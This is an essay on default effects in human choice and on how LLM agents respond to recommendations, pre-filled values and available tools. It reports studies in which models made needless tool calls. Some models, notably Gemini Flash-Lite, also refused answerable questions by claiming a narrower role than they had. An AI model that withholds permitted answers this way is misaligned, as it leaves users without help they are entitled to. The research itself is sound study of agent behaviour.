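In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and to decide whether to be organ donors. Among those told that residents were donors unless they opted out, 82% chose to be donors, compared with 42% of those told that residents had to opt in. Among those who had to choose with no default, 79% chose to be donors.

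Donation rates under the two defaults differed by 40 percentage points. Making donation the default raised the rate only three points above what people chose with no default, so nearly all the difference came from the default of not donating. Participants could change their answer with one click, so physical effort can hardly explain the difference.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent rates for organ donation in European countries. The rate was 12% in Germany, where people had to opt in, and 99.98% in Austria, where they had to opt out. But the Austrian figure counts everyone who hadn't opted out, including people who had never thought about it. Similarly, a log would show heavy use of a tool that runs unless the agent declines, even if the agent took no notice of it.

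Actual donations differed much less. After adjusting for religion, education and medical infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out countries had 16.4 donors per million people and opt-in countries had 14.1. Families can object to a donation, and hospitals need the means to carry it out. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the evidence, calls presumed consent one factor among many.

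Retirement saving shows how defaults affect decisions with real money at stake. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) compared employees hired before and after a US company began enrolling new staff automatically in its 401(k), a workplace savings plan. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that 86% of new employees joined when membership was the default, compared with 50% when it wasn't. Many of those enrolled automatically also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

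Such defaults can last for years. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) found that half of automatically enrolled participants still had the default contribution rate and fund after three years. More people saved, but the default rate was low and the default fund was conservative. These effects roughly cancelled out on average, so the default greatly changed who saved but had little effect on total savings.

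### Three explanations for default effects

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets that compared opting out with opting in. Defaults had an average effect of d = 0.68, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.68 standard deviations. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the average difference was 27 percentage points. This difference is between two opposite defaults, so it will tend to be larger than the effect of adding a default to a choice that had none.

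The datasets covered 73,675 people, but 41,952 of them were in a single dataset. Results also varied widely. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 46 datasets, not significant in ten, and significant in the opposite direction in two.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why people keep a default:

- Ease: keeping the default takes less effort than changing it.
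- Endorsement: people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.
- Endowment: people feel that they already have the default option, and giving it up feels like a loss.

Two trained raters judged how far each study's design involved endorsement, endowment and ease. Effects were larger in studies that scored higher on endorsement or endowment, though the result for endowment was no longer statistically significant under a stricter analysis. Ease made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to change the default, so they were unlikely to show one. Outside the laboratory, the effort required can vary a lot. Chile, for example, went from letting people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box to requiring a notarised statement.

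These ratings are rough, and most of the variation between studies remained unexplained. They support endorsement as part of the explanation but don't rule out ease.

### The dispute over nudges

A default is one kind of nudge, a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues covered 447 effects from 212 publications on nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of d = 0.43, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

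Researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds a large effect, so an average over published studies can be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates and removes this bias. The table gives the average effects, with the range of plausible values in brackets for two of the rows:

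| Kind of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise result from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |

The correction removes almost all of the effect of information and reminders. The evidence on structure is inconclusive, but it leans towards a real effect when the analysis uses only the most precise results. The structure group combines defaults with other changes to how options are arranged, so it doesn't give a corrected figure for defaults alone.

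Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections on the full set of nudges and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They still name defaults as an exception, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. This isn't independent support, and Daniel Goldstein, who co-wrote the organ donation study, also co-wrote this letter.

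Still, one of these corrections, the trim-and-fill method, gives very different results for defaults and for nudges in general. It looks for a lopsided pattern in the published results and estimates what is missing. It cut the average effect for all nudges from 0.43 to 0.08 but raised the average for defaults from 0.68 to 0.80, because the missing default studies seemed to be ones with larger effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about their checks for bias because the studies vary so much, but publication bias doesn't appear to have created the default effect.

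The blog Data Colada argued that an average over such different nudges is meaningless. Maier and colleagues' reply, Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, agreed that the variety of studies is an important issue. The objection also applies to defaults, though less strongly. Defaults can have large effects on people, but the 27-point figure doesn't predict the effect of the next default, and it is even less of a guide to the effect of a default on an agent.

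### The basket game

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game that other researchers had designed for people. Each basket contains several types of prize. Players know how many points each type is worth, but must spend two points to see how many of one type a basket holds. They then choose a basket and receive the value of its prizes. For example, a basket with five 23-point prizes and four 7-point prizes yields 143 points, so a player who had spent six points on three looks would keep 137.

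In half of the games, players could first accept or decline the basket with the most prizes in total. People chose that basket 51% of the time without this offer and 88% of the time with it. With the offer, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-Mini chose it about 100% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about 90% of the time.

Gemini's behaviour was quite different from what its figure suggests. Unless its prompt included examples of people playing, Gemini declined the offer every time. It must then have chosen the same basket in most of those games.

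Cherep and colleagues call the offered basket a default, but it isn't one by the definition used here. The instructions described it as the "recommended basket", and players had to say whether they wanted it. A model answered by calling a tool, so a blank reply would not have selected the basket. The game therefore compares how people and models respond to a recommendation. The tool for answering was on the list even in games without an offer, so its availability can't explain the difference.

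The recommendation was also good, so a player could do well in this game by accepting it every time without thinking. Four models that always accepted it earned an average of 179.5 points, compared with 175 for people, who were choosier. GPT-4o earned only 163 without the offer.

Most of the models accepted the default basket even when another was better. People accepted it less often overall, but they were no better at avoiding it when it was the wrong choice. Players had to answer before they could look inside any basket, so these results are weaker evidence of poor judgment than they seem.

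A second version of the game better tests whether models follow advice too readily. In this version, the message suggested a random basket and revealed its highest prize count, as in "Consider basket 5 - it has 6 B prizes!" When the suggestion came at the start, people chose that basket 37% of the time, while the models chose it between 62% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 99% (Claude 3 Haiku) of the time.

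These suggestions could lower scores. People earned about 171 points without a suggestion and 172 with an early one. GPT-4o also earned 171 without a suggestion, but no model earned more than 159 with an early one, so GPT-4o lost at least 12 points.

When the suggestion came after a player had provisionally chosen a basket, people took it 34% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash took it 13% of the time and o3-Mini 15%, although both had followed early suggestions much more often than people did. A general eagerness to please can't easily explain this reversal.

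### Newer models and more reasoning

These models are old, but *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) repeated the work with 14 models, including several from 2025. GPT-5 Mini accepted the recommended basket 99% of the time. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ significantly from people on either the recommended basket or the random suggestions. They also earned about as much as people when they received suggestions.

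GPT-5's choices depended heavily on how much it reasoned. With minimal reasoning, it accepted the recommended basket 99% of the time, but with medium reasoning it accepted less often than people did. When the suggestion came early, GPT-5 took the suggested basket 64% of the time with minimal reasoning and 60% with low reasoning, compared with 35% for people in this analysis. The random suggestions therefore still influenced it at the low setting, which a developer might choose to save money.

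Reasoning also adds to the expense. In games with the recommended basket, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much with low reasoning as with minimal, and about 100 times as much with medium. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with a recommendation as without one, perhaps because it used the extra tokens to assess the recommendation.

People show a similar pattern when they have more time. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments and a meta-analysis in which defaults that favoured the desired action helped most when people had to decide quickly, and gave little or no advantage when they had longer. Both people and agents have more reason to rely on whatever guidance the set-up provides when they can't examine the options.

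### Numbers already filled in

A study of models from 2026 comes closer to testing a true default. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models play two four-player games. In one, each player takes up to 30 tokens from a shared resource, and each token is worth less as the group takes more. In the other, each player contributes up to 30 tokens, and everyone loses their contribution if the total falls short of 60.

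The prompt gave a number for the model's move, such as "Your extraction this round: 26", followed by a sentence saying that the model could choose another. The researchers read off the probability of each answer directly, instead of asking many times, and calculated:

pull = P(number, when pre-filled) − P(number, with no default)

They tested four versions of the sentence. The table shows the average pull in percentage points for each game. It then shows how likely four of the models were to take 26 tokens when the prompt had filled in that number. Taking 26 is neither best for the group nor the best reply to players who reason selfishly, so there is no obvious reason to choose it.

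| Sentence after the number | Pull, taking | Pull, contributing | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 53 | 41 | 98% | 27% | 27% | 1% |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 70 | 43 | 92% | 88% | 90% | 0% |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 42 | 15 | 97% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
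| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 70 | 32 | 100% | 38% | 90% | 0% |

All four sentences leave the model equally free to choose, yet Qwen's chance of taking 26 ranged from zero to 90% depending on the sentence. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the choice of model. This is true of Qwen, but GPT-5.1 nearly always took 26 and Llama almost never did, whatever the sentence. In the contribution game, the pre-filled number had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 or Gemma 4 31B, one of Google's open models.

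Models also seemed to respond more to a pre-filled number they wouldn't otherwise have favoured. With the first sentence in the taking game, the average pull was 58 points for such numbers and 25 for a model's own favourite. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since pre-filling 18 can add at most 25 points if a model already has a 75% chance of choosing it.

The researchers switched off reasoning in the GPT models and told all the models to give only their choice. An agent that reasons before acting might be less affected by a pre-filled number, since GPT-5 was much less likely to accept a recommended basket when it reasoned more. The researchers didn't test Claude or Gemini models because the method needs probabilities that those models' developers don't provide.

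### Which human explanations fit a model

Ease can't explain why a pre-filled number influences a model's answer. The model had to write a number either way, and writing 26 takes about as much work as writing 18. Accepting and declining the recommended basket also took one tool call each. A model can still respond to penalties that are part of its task. In another version of the basket game, looking at one type of prize deducted one point instead of three. Even when that prize wasn't the most valuable, GPT-5 Mini looked at it first 95% of the time, compared with 57% for people.

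An optional tool input would be a fairer test of whether agents keep defaults because it is easier, since the agent writes less when it leaves the input out. Researchers could compare how often an agent keeps the default of metres when it can omit the units and when it has to write them.

Endowment is harder to apply to models. An employee who has been in a savings plan for years may feel that the plan is theirs, but a model playing a single round has had nothing to get used to. It might still imitate how people write about what they own, and the words "your extraction" could encourage this. None of these experiments tests that possibility. A test would compare "your current setting" with "an available setting" while keeping the consequences the same.

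Endorsement requires only text that a model can read as advice, without any role for effort or ownership. It fits the basket game well because the instructions openly recommended a basket. It fits the pre-filled numbers less well. Naming the system as the source of a suggestion should strengthen the endorsement, but the pull rose only in the taking game, from 53 to 70 points, and fell from 41 to 32 in the contribution game.

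A model may also repeat a number only because the number appears in its prompt. Montero-Porras and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from this kind of anchoring, from following instructions or from patterns in the training data. A prompt that mentioned 26 for an unrelated reason, such as a participant number, would help to distinguish these explanations.

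## Why the presence of a tool changes behaviour

There are five possible explanations for why an unneeded tool changes a model's behaviour. The model may treat a listed tool as a hint about what to do, much as people often keep a default because they take it as advice. Training may also have rewarded tool use, the model may misjudge what it knows, the request may happen to fit the tool's inputs, or the extra text may distract the model.

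Models make tool calls they don't need, and some fail to give answers they know even when they make no call. The explanations for these failures can overlap, because training could have produced any of the other four tendencies. But they predict different results when someone changes the tool, the prompt or the training.

### What a list of tools suggests

Someone usually chose the tools an agent is given. A developer is more likely to include a tide tool in an app for sailors than in one for lawyers, so the tool is evidence about the app. A model that has learned such patterns could use the toolset to infer what users want, and perhaps also what it is allowed to discuss.

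Psychologists have developed a similar theory for people, in which a speaker's choice between descriptions of the same fact can reveal something beyond the fact itself. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe an experiment in which participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times, then reported the result. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of those whose die had only one black side described the result in terms of black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Speakers tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

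Listeners seem to use this information. In another experiment, participants had a full glass of water and an empty one. They poured water from one into the other, then put a glass on a marked spot. They were more likely to choose the originally full glass when asked for a "half-empty" cup than when asked for a "half-full" one. Their answers to later questions showed that they hadn't realised what the experiment was about.

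The argument behind this is a short piece of probability. Suppose that a speaker will use either description A or description B, and that C is some fact the listener cares about:

if P(says A | C) > P(says A | not C), then P(C | says A) > P(C | says B)

If speakers are more likely to say A when C is true, hearing A is evidence for C. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions information equivalent only if the listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. "75% lean" and "25% fat" describe the same beef, but they may not meet this standard. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the view that "75% lean" implies that beef is typically fattier, and that this is a good reason to rate the 75% lean beef higher.

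In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein applied the same reasoning to defaults for organ donation and retirement saving. People who were willing to be donors were more likely to think that donation should be the default. A policymaker's choice of default was therefore evidence of their views, and people did treat it that way. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports a successful replication with 602 people, which added a condition with no default. Participants still drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitudes. This is the nearest human parallel to bare availability, although asking people about those attitudes may itself prompt them to form an opinion.

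The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume what a speaker says is relevant, which is a more general reason to expect such inferences. If a developer supplies a tool for definite integrals and none for indefinite ones, the model might take the omission as deliberate. This could explain why answers about indefinite integrals got so much worse in the experiment by Paturi and colleagues.

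Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat a tool's narrow scope as a limit on what they may answer. Their best evidence is that most of the lost answers returned when they told models that tools are optional. But the same instruction told models not to refuse, which might have restored the answers regardless of why they were lost. Models also don't always make this inference, since GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were given the same tools and lost almost no answers.

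A better test would change what the model can infer from the tool list without telling it how to respond. Researchers could state in the prompt that the software picked the tool at random from a large catalogue. A random choice is no evidence of the developer's wishes, so if the model had been treating the tool as such evidence, it should again give the answers it stopped giving when the tool was added. Under the other explanations, its answers should change little.

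### Whether the inference is a mistake

McKenzie, Liersch and Sher argue in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* that rational, social reasons explain framing and default effects at least in part. A model that draws conclusions from the tools it has could likewise be reasoning well.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 apps are only for questions about tides, and all 10 list a tide tool. The other 90 are general assistants, and 10 of them also list the tool. A model that sees the tool should raise its estimate that the app is only for tides from 10% to 50%.

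The model should still give the charge of a neutron, even if it thinks there is an even chance that the app is only about tides. A tide app's purpose isn't a ban on other questions, and its developer would probably not mind a correct answer to a stray one. If the app is a general assistant, the user would be annoyed by a refusal.

The inference also depends on how the tools were chosen, because Sher and McKenzie's argument works only if the speaker's choice varies with the fact in question. If a coding assistant lists web search with every request, the tool's presence is not evidence that a particular request needs a search. A model trained on examples in which developers picked tools to suit the task may not have learned to disregard the tool's presence in such cases.

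### Training that rewards calls

In one common kind of training, a model attempts problems and earns a reward when its final answer is correct. Zeng and colleagues argue that this encourages needless calls because the reward takes no account of what a call costs. They express the decision like this:

call the tool if P(correct | tool) − P(correct | no tool) > (λ/R) × (extra cost of calling)

R is the reward for a correct answer, and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. When λ is zero, any improvement in accuracy makes a tool call worthwhile.

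Zeng and colleagues counted calls to a Python interpreter while they trained Qwen2.5 models in this way. On competition maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8. They then trained models further with a balanced reward, which deducted 0.05 for each call in a correct solution and favoured correct solutions with few calls. The table shows accuracy and the average number of calls per problem:

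| Model and reward | Primary-school problems | 2024 competition | 2025 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original model | 60.7%, 1.5 calls | 10.4%, 1.4 calls | 2.9%, 1.5 calls |
| 7B, correctness only | 92.3%, 2.2 calls | 40.0%, 4.5 calls | 23.3%, 8.6 calls |
| 7B, balanced | 92.4%, 0.3 calls | 35.8%, 2.3 calls | 24.2%, 2.5 calls |
| 32B, original model | 91.4%, 1.0 calls | 23.3%, 1.4 calls | 15.0%, 1.4 calls |
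| 32B, correctness only | 94.1%, 0.5 calls | 56.9%, 3.2 calls | 54.7%, 4.1 calls |
| 32B, balanced | 94.9%, 0.1 calls | 59.2%, 1.5 calls | 53.3%, 1.7 calls |

Zeng and colleagues report that the balanced reward cut tool calls by 66.7% in the smaller model and 60.7% in the larger one, though the figures in their table work out to about 58% for the larger model. Average accuracy fell by about one point in the smaller model and rose by about half a point in the larger one, so most of the calls it removed can't have been necessary.

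Rewarding only correctness didn't always increase tool calls. On the primary-school problems, the larger model made half as many calls after this training. Calls increased mainly on competition problems, where accuracy also rose greatly, though the training included worked examples as well as rewards. This is good evidence that rewarding only correctness leaves needless calls in place, but weaker evidence that it teaches models to use tools on problems they find easy.

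The formula also can't explain calls that make a model less accurate, because a reward for correctness would discourage those too. The theory needs a further premise to explain them, for example that a habit learned on hard problems carries over to easy ones.

Some evidence suggests that models bring habits to a new toolset. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, removed the list of tools and recorded which tool each of six models named in ten attempts at the same request. Each model named the same tool in an average of 61% to 78% of its attempts, depending on the model.

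When the tool list was restored, but with the correct tool replaced by an equivalent one under a different name, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of choosing a wrong or nonexistent tool rose from 22.7% to 50.4%. For four newer, stronger models, the rate rose from 4–9% to 20–31%. In a related test, errors were most common on requests for which a model had most consistently named the same tool.

Some of this consistency may only reflect how obvious certain names are, since most programmers would also guess that a weather tool has "weather" in its name. The experiment also tests which tool a model picks, not whether it needs one.

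An available tool can keep a model from answering even when the model doesn't call it. Training could explain this too, but through a different kind of reward. A model can pass the Berkeley benchmark's test for irrelevant tools without answering the question, and one trained on similar examples might learn to decline whenever its tools don't fit. None of these experiments tests this explanation, but it would account for why Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tends to refuse without making many calls.

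Differences in training are also an obvious reason why models respond so differently to identical text, but this explains little until someone identifies which training matters. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same maths problems, penalising tool calls in only one, then give each copy the tide tool and unrelated questions. If the copy trained without the penalty also called the tide tool more often, the likely cause would be a general habit of calling tools.

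### What the model knows about itself

A model might call a calculator because it underestimates its ability to do the sum without one. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools. On problems it solved less than 20% of the time, it often made no calls. They describe this as a "knowledge epistemic illusion", meaning that the model's estimate of its own knowledge is wrong.

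One attempt to correct this used pairs of correct solutions to the same problem to train models to prefer the solution with fewer tool calls. Calls fell by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% in ReTool-32B, a model specially trained to use tools, while accuracy rose slightly in both. But this training directly teaches a model to make fewer calls, so it could work just as well on a model that judged its own knowledge correctly and called tools out of habit.

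Sun and colleagues looked for a better judgement in the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on 900 tasks to predict from these numbers whether the model would fail a task without a tool. The probe used the state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then used it to make predictions for 2,250 other tasks.

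Across six open models, the probe had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen task that needs the tool above a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1.

Sun and colleagues then had the software begin each reply with a sentence, based on the probe's prediction, stating whether the model needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Asking models to use tools sparingly cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The probe-based method was also more selective, removing 0.66 calls per easy task and 0.24 per hard one. The Llama models only partly followed the opening sentence, so the software had to force the format of their replies.

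Cheng and colleagues trained one probe on models' internal states to predict whether a model needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of those states. The two directions were almost perpendicular in the final layers at the end of the prompt, where the model computes its next token. If models called tools because they needed them, the directions should have been similar.

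In most cases where need and action didn't match, the probe for need was right but the model acted otherwise. This happened even when the probe was very confident. Cheng and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap".

They also made the software follow the probe, forcing a call when it predicted a need and preventing one when it didn't. It is useful to compare the results with a rule of never calling the tool. The figures for that rule come from the full sets of questions, while the others come from the 30% that the researchers kept for testing:

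| Model and questions | Wrong decisions, model alone | Wrong decisions, never calling | Wrong decisions, following the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 26.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 28.7% | 27.9% | 15.9% |

Taking the calculator away could have produced most of Qwen3-8B's improvement on arithmetic. Llama's results are more impressive, because following the probe cut its wrong decisions by roughly half or more, while never calling the tool would have helped little or not at all.

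It is less clear that the models know when they need a tool. Long sums are harder than short ones, so a probe could do well by detecting the length of a sum. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is easier to see in arithmetic, and their probe for need did worse on factual questions. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, the easy tasks include naming the capital of France and computing a standard code for the word "hello". A probe could identify the harder one by recognising the type of task, without detecting anything about the model's view of itself.

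One way to check would be to train the probe on another model's successes and failures. If the probe predicted the first model's failures equally well, it would be measuring general difficulty. If it did noticeably worse, the internal states would contain something specific to the first model's abilities. A classifier given only the question's text would also be a useful comparison.

The two accounts partly differ over what counts as judgement. These models misjudge their need for tools if judgement means whatever guides their actions, but if it includes any information a probe can recover, they often judge correctly and fail to act on it. Asking a model, just before it acts, how likely it is to succeed without the tool would help to distinguish the accounts. Low confidence on easy problems would support Zeng and colleagues, while accurate confidence followed by a needless call would support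 the knowing-doing gap.

Neither account easily explains cases where having a tool stops a model from answering a question even though it never calls the tool. Flash-Lite answered nearly all of the memory questions when it had no tool, so it didn't generally treat its knowledge as unreliable. When asked about the anemometer, it replied that it could only provide weather information, which was a claim about its role.

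### Requests that fit the tool's inputs

Suppose a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, and the only available tool checks prices for Nintendo Switch games. The tool takes a title and a region, and the request supplies both. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* uses the term "structural alignment bias" for the tendency to use the tool in such cases.

Its main dataset has 5,050 cases like this one, where any call is a mistake. Five small models began a call in 10.5% to 41.9% of them. When the researchers paired each request with a random tool instead, the rate never exceeded 0.16%. When they added up to four more inputs to the tool, each with a matching detail in the request, the rate rose to as high as 90.4%.

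A random tool differs in both subject and inputs, so this comparison overstates the effect of the inputs. The researchers therefore kept the tool's name and purpose and replaced only one input with something the request didn't mention, such as whether to include add-ons for the game. Calls fell by 58% in Qwen3-8B and by 83% in Watt-Tool, a model trained to use tools. The inputs clearly matter, but Qwen3-8B still called the altered tools about a fifth of the time, down from about half, perhaps because the subject was right or the other inputs still fitted.

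The researchers also traced the effect to attention weights, which control how much the model draws on one part of the text while processing another. One group of weights seemed to track whether the tool suited the user's goal, and another seemed to match details of the request to the tool's inputs. Strengthening the first and weakening the second reduced needless calls by an average of 45.6 percentage points, compared with 11.2 points for an instruction to refuse unsuitable tools. Accuracy on ordinary tasks with one correct tool fell by four points in Qwen3-8B and by at most two in the other models.

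The researchers leave open whether the bias arises in general training or in training on tools. When a developer supplies sensible tools, matching inputs usually indicate that a tool is suitable. A model could learn this shortcut from successful calls, or it could be making the kind of inference that people make from a speaker's choice.

Matching inputs can explain why a model makes needless calls, but not why a model that makes no call withholds an answer it knows. If this explanation is right, needless calls should cluster on questions that supply the tool's inputs. For example, a question about a neutron's charge supplies both the substance and the property that a chemical lookup takes. Paturi and colleagues' records could show whether Llama 3.3 70B called its tools mostly on questions like this.

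### Distraction by extra text

A tool's definition adds text for the model to process, and each call adds more. Zeng and colleagues suggest that tools lower accuracy on easy problems because calls add text that contains no new information and interferes with the model's reasoning. When they trained ReTool-32B to make fewer calls, its accuracy rose by about three points, which fits this explanation. But the gain could also have come from the model having fewer chances to write faulty code or misread a result.

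Distraction could also occur before any call. This might be why irrelevant notes about response times changed how often DeepSeek-V3.2 used its tools.

Distraction is a poor explanation for the largest losses of answers. Paturi and colleagues' instruction made the prompt several sentences longer, which should have worsened any distraction caused by length, but it restored most of the missing answers. Flash-Lite also fell 76 points when given a single tool definition, while Grok was unharmed. In its reply about the anemometer, Flash-Lite said that it could only discuss the weather, which was the subject of its tool. A distracted model would more plausibly have given a wrong answer.

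*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* also distinguishes irrelevant tools from other irrelevant text. A tool can change the correct response from making a call to refusing one, whereas an irrelevant paragraph leaves it unchanged. This distinction matters less for the memory questions, where the correct response was the same with and without the tool.

If a tool definition does harm by distracting the model, replacing it with unrelated prose of the same length should do as much harm, and doubling the length should do more. Losses of a few points, such as GPT-5.2's on the maths problems, are the most likely to fit this pattern.

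### Needless calls and lost answers

The explanations cover different parts of the evidence:

| Explanation | Needless calls | Answers lost without a call |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from the toolset | Yes, if the tool seems to be wanted | Yes, if the tool seems to set a limit |
| Training | Yes, if calls cost nothing | Only if training also rewarded declining |
| Misjudged knowledge | Yes | Only if the tool makes the model doubt itself |
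| Knowing-doing gap | Yes | Not as studied |
| Matching inputs | Yes | No |
| Distraction | Possibly | Small losses, but hardly the largest |

Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B both lost most of their answers, but probably for different reasons. Flash-Lite rarely called the tool and described its role too narrowly, which suggests an inference about scope or a learned habit of declining. Llama called the tool on most of the memory questions, which suggests that the cause was training, matching inputs or the text around the tool list.

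Inference from the toolset can explain both failures, but its flexibility is a weakness. A model might infer from a tool that it should use the tool, or that it should answer only requests the tool is meant for. Unless researchers say in advance which inference they expect from a particular tool, almost any change in behaviour will fit the explanation. The test with a randomly chosen tool avoids this problem because the explanation predicts that either effect should shrink.

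### Similar behaviour in people

The inference theory is the easiest to extend from people to models, because its probability argument requires only that the options someone offers depend on something the chooser wants to know. The argument applies to Sen's guest, an employee with a default pension and a model with a weather tool. The process could still differ, since a person may think about what the policymaker believes, while a model may have learned only that certain tools tend to appear with certain replies.

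The habits of people and models are harder to compare. A person who looks up facts they already know loses time with each search, which gives them a reason to stop, whereas a model trained without a penalty for tool calls has no equivalent pressure. Both might overuse a tool, but adding a small penalty during training should reduce the model's overuse only if the lack of a penalty caused it.

*Default pull* lists four causes of human default effects: inattention, loss aversion, the information in the choice of default, and the time or money it takes to switch. Of these, only the information in someone's choice transfers directly to a tool that is merely available. Inattention, for example, would reduce needless calls, because an agent's default is not to call the tool.

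A model may favour a tool because its inputs are easy to fill, much as the students who chose between beers may have favoured the target because it was easy to compare with the decoy. The parallel is loose, because the students could save effort by making the easy comparison, while a model that calls an irrelevant tool often writes more than a short answer would need.

Long lists may also have similar effects on people and models for different reasons. A shopper may give up partway through forty jams because comparing them is tiring. A model processes all forty tool definitions before it starts writing, so if it chooses badly, fatigue isn't the reason. Grouping similar options might still help both.
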